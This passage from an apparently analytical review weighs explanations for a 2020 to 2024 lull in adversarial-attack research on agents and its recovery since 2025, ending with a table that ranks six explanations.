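Early attacks on agents borrowed heavily from image classification, so later researchers may have seen little left to do. Attacks on tabular models followed a similar course. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that most of the gradient attacks they reviewed were adapted from image attacks, and that the most cited papers all appeared between 2018 and 2021. But older papers have had more time to be cited, so those dates are weak evidence of where the best ideas came from.

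The new sources of guidance in attacks from 2025 and 2026 count strongly against this explanation, at least for now. Attackers can also find strategies that have no equivalent for a single image. On stairs, the attacker trained by Shi and colleagues turned the robot towards the edge before making it fall, whereas on flat ground it attacked at once.

A shortage of ideas could still have contributed to the lull if researchers took several years to move beyond adapting image attacks. Finding more papers from 2020 to 2024 with new methods would refute that version too, and the attack on the walking robot is already one example of such a method.

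### Ranking the explanations

The table ranks the explanations by how well they fit the lull, the recovery and the falling share of adversarial research.

| Rank | Explanation | Lull, 2020 to 2024 | Recovery since 2025 | Falling share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work under other names | Partly, since some papers are easy to miss | Compatible | Good fit |
| 2 | Language models | Began too early | Poor fit | Good fit |
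| 3 | Adversarial opponents | Good timing, unknown numbers | No clear link | Small effect at most |
| 4 | Implausible threat | Possible | Poor fit | Possible |
| 5 | White-box tests suffice | Weak support | Poor fit | Weak support |
| 6 | Ideas ran out | Possible | Contradicted | Possible |

Work under other names ranks first because specific papers support it, including at least one that the yearly count missed. It ranks only slightly above the second explanation because the growth of research on language models contributes to both. The order of the lower four is much less certain. Adversarial opponents rank above doubts about the threat mainly because those doubts should have kept discouraging research on attacks after 2024, but didn't.
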